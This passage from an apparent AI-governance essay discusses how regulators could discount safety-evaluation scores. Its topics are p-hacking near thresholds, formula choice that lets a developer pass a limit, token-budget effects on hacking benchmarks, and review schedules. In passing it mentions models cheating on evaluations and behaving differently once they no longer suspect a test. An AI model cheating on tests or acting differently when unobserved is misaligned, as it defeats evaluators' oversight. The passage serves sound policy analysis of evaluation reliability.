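An AI regulator could look for the same pattern in safety results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that if researchers try a second analysis only when the first one fails, their results always have a jump at the threshold, which honest results would not have. A large jump might be detectable with few results. In *Analysis of indications for selectively missing results in comparative registry-based studies*, 11 of the 13 results close to the significance threshold were on the significant side. If both sides were equally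 likely, a split at least that favourable would happen about once in 90 times. But to make this check possible, developers would have to publish exact counts, which they rarely do.

A developer can also get past a line by choosing a convenient formula. The invented test had 2 successes in 1,000 attempts, and the exact 95 percent bound was 0.63 percent, or 1.26 percent after doubling, which fails the 1 percent limit. A common textbook formula adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate:

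0.2% + 1.645 × 0.141% = 0.43%

Doubling that gives 0.86 percent, which passes. The textbook formula is unreliable for rare events and gives a bound of zero after a perfect score, but a developer could defend using it by citing many textbooks. A discount rule therefore has to specify both the formula and the confidence level.

Stricter thresholds reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Big little lies* discusses a proposal by 72 researchers to lower the usual significance limit from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. In its simulations, the highest rates of false findings fell substantially even with p-hacking. For a researcher who tries ten independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, the stricter limit lowers the chance of at least one significant result from 40 percent to 5 percent, which is still ten times the 0.5 percent limit.

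Replacing the pass mark with an interval may not help much either, because people will look for results on the favourable side of a threshold as long as something they want depends on it. Shafer traces p-hacking to nineteenth-century France, where it grew out of teaching people to calculate what we now call confidence intervals, long before anyone used the term "p-value".

### Learning the discount from past errors

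The EU code directs developers to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and a regulator could use the same records to set a discount. For each past assessment, the regulator would need the result first reported and the result that a better test of the same model later found. *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* (2017) describes this procedure for forecasts of assets' future value. The forecaster makes ordinary forecasts, then finds the fixed percentage markdown that would have led to the lowest cost, given that some errors are more expensive than others.

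AI evaluation now has some of these records, mostly about test budgets. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a model can use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

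| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
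| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A flat discount would fit these results badly. The average gain across the five benchmarks is about 5 points, which is 7 points too small for two of them and too large for the other three. The cost formula doesn't solve this problem. The best single allowance is the median, 1.3 points, if k is 1, and 11.7 points if k is between 1.5 and 4. Five benchmarks are too few to set a rate, and a separate allowance for each kind of test would make more sense. Even on the two benchmarks with large gains, the margins around the averages were nearly as large as the averages.

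The gain also depends on what counts as a usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured the TerminalBench gain from the top of the range evaluators normally use. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing on the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper about TerminalBench, calls any fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point". It reports that most of the gap between two programs for running the same models disappeared when the models had up to 32 times the original time limit, because the better program's advantage was mainly speed. A developer that can choose the budget may be able to change its score by more than any discount would.

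The errors have been largest in hacking, where they matter most for safety. AISI estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models have an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to roughly 14 hours. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate on a small budget might reach 30 percent on a large one, enough to cross a danger threshold.

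Past errors may not predict future ones well, however. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a discount based on last year's models would probably be too small for this year's. Evaluations can also overestimate a model's capabilities, for example when the model cheats, so AISI checks its transcripts for cheating by hand.

For this error, paying for the larger test would usually be better than applying a discount. In AISI's March 2026 tests, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed would cost about $3,600, which is very little for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model.

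Other errors have no such record. Nobody has a large set of cases showing how often safeguards failed in testing and later against real attackers, or how a model behaved once it no longer suspected a test. Developers could start collecting the first kind of data by comparing each safety case with the attacks they detect after release. But they would miss undetected attacks, so the record would make their tests look more accurate than they were.

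### A sliding scale

A smooth formula, such as the TREES deduction, avoids the jumps between bands, but it needs a measured quantity as its input. For sampling error, the input is the number of trials and failures, and for the test budget it could be how fast the score was still rising when the test stopped.

Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks with 25 million tokens per attempt and 43 percent with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points on its hacking tasks. If a well-funded attacker could use 400 million tokens, which is three more doublings, the regulator would add 9 points and treat the score as 52 percent. If the score had stopped rising at 25 million, the regulator would add nothing. A developer could then reduce its discount by running a longer test that showed the score levelling off.

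Evaluators already have the data for this if they record when in each attempt the model succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope at the end of each test and found that, on the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving noticeably at 50 million tokens. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. However, the regulator is extrapolating, and a model might level off just after the test ends or find a new approach that a longer test would have revealed.

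A smooth discount still leads to a sudden change if the final decision is pass or fail. A regulator could make the decision gradual too, by letting the score determine how many people get access to the model or how closely the developer must monitor them. Developers would then gain less from crossing any one threshold, so they would have less reason to manipulate results near it.

### Experts and scheduled reviews

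Where records are missing, experts can estimate the distribution of an error. The regulator then needs a way to identify good estimators, such as asking them questions whose answers it will soon know. This is possible for some errors in AI evaluations. For example, before a longer test, the regulator could ask experts how much the score will rise, then give more weight to those who come close. It can't check their judgement about catastrophes this way. Being good at predicting test scores also doesn't give someone special authority to decide how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay. Raman and colleagues want governments to set acceptable levels of harm after consulting a wide range of people, including specialists in fields such as national security and human rights.

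*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists both setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept as unresolved problems. A regulator could publish a provisional discount rate, the reasons for it and a review date instead of waiting for agreement on these problems, which would take a long time.

The review would have to come soon. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that two newer models had substantially exceeded both trends. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one, so a margin based on the earlier estimate could be badly out of date within a year. The FDA kept its 1.8 and 1.3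 limits for diabetes drugs for just over eleven years, which would be far too long here.

If rates are reviewed often, a developer that expects a stricter rate in January might rush a release in December, and companies would lobby before every review. The regulator could limit both problems by setting the review dates and the formula in advance, so that only new data change the rate. It could also make some reviews automatic. If a later test finds that a model's true score was further from the reported score than the discount allowed for, the regulator would immediately review the rate for that kind of test and check other recent safety cases that relied on it.
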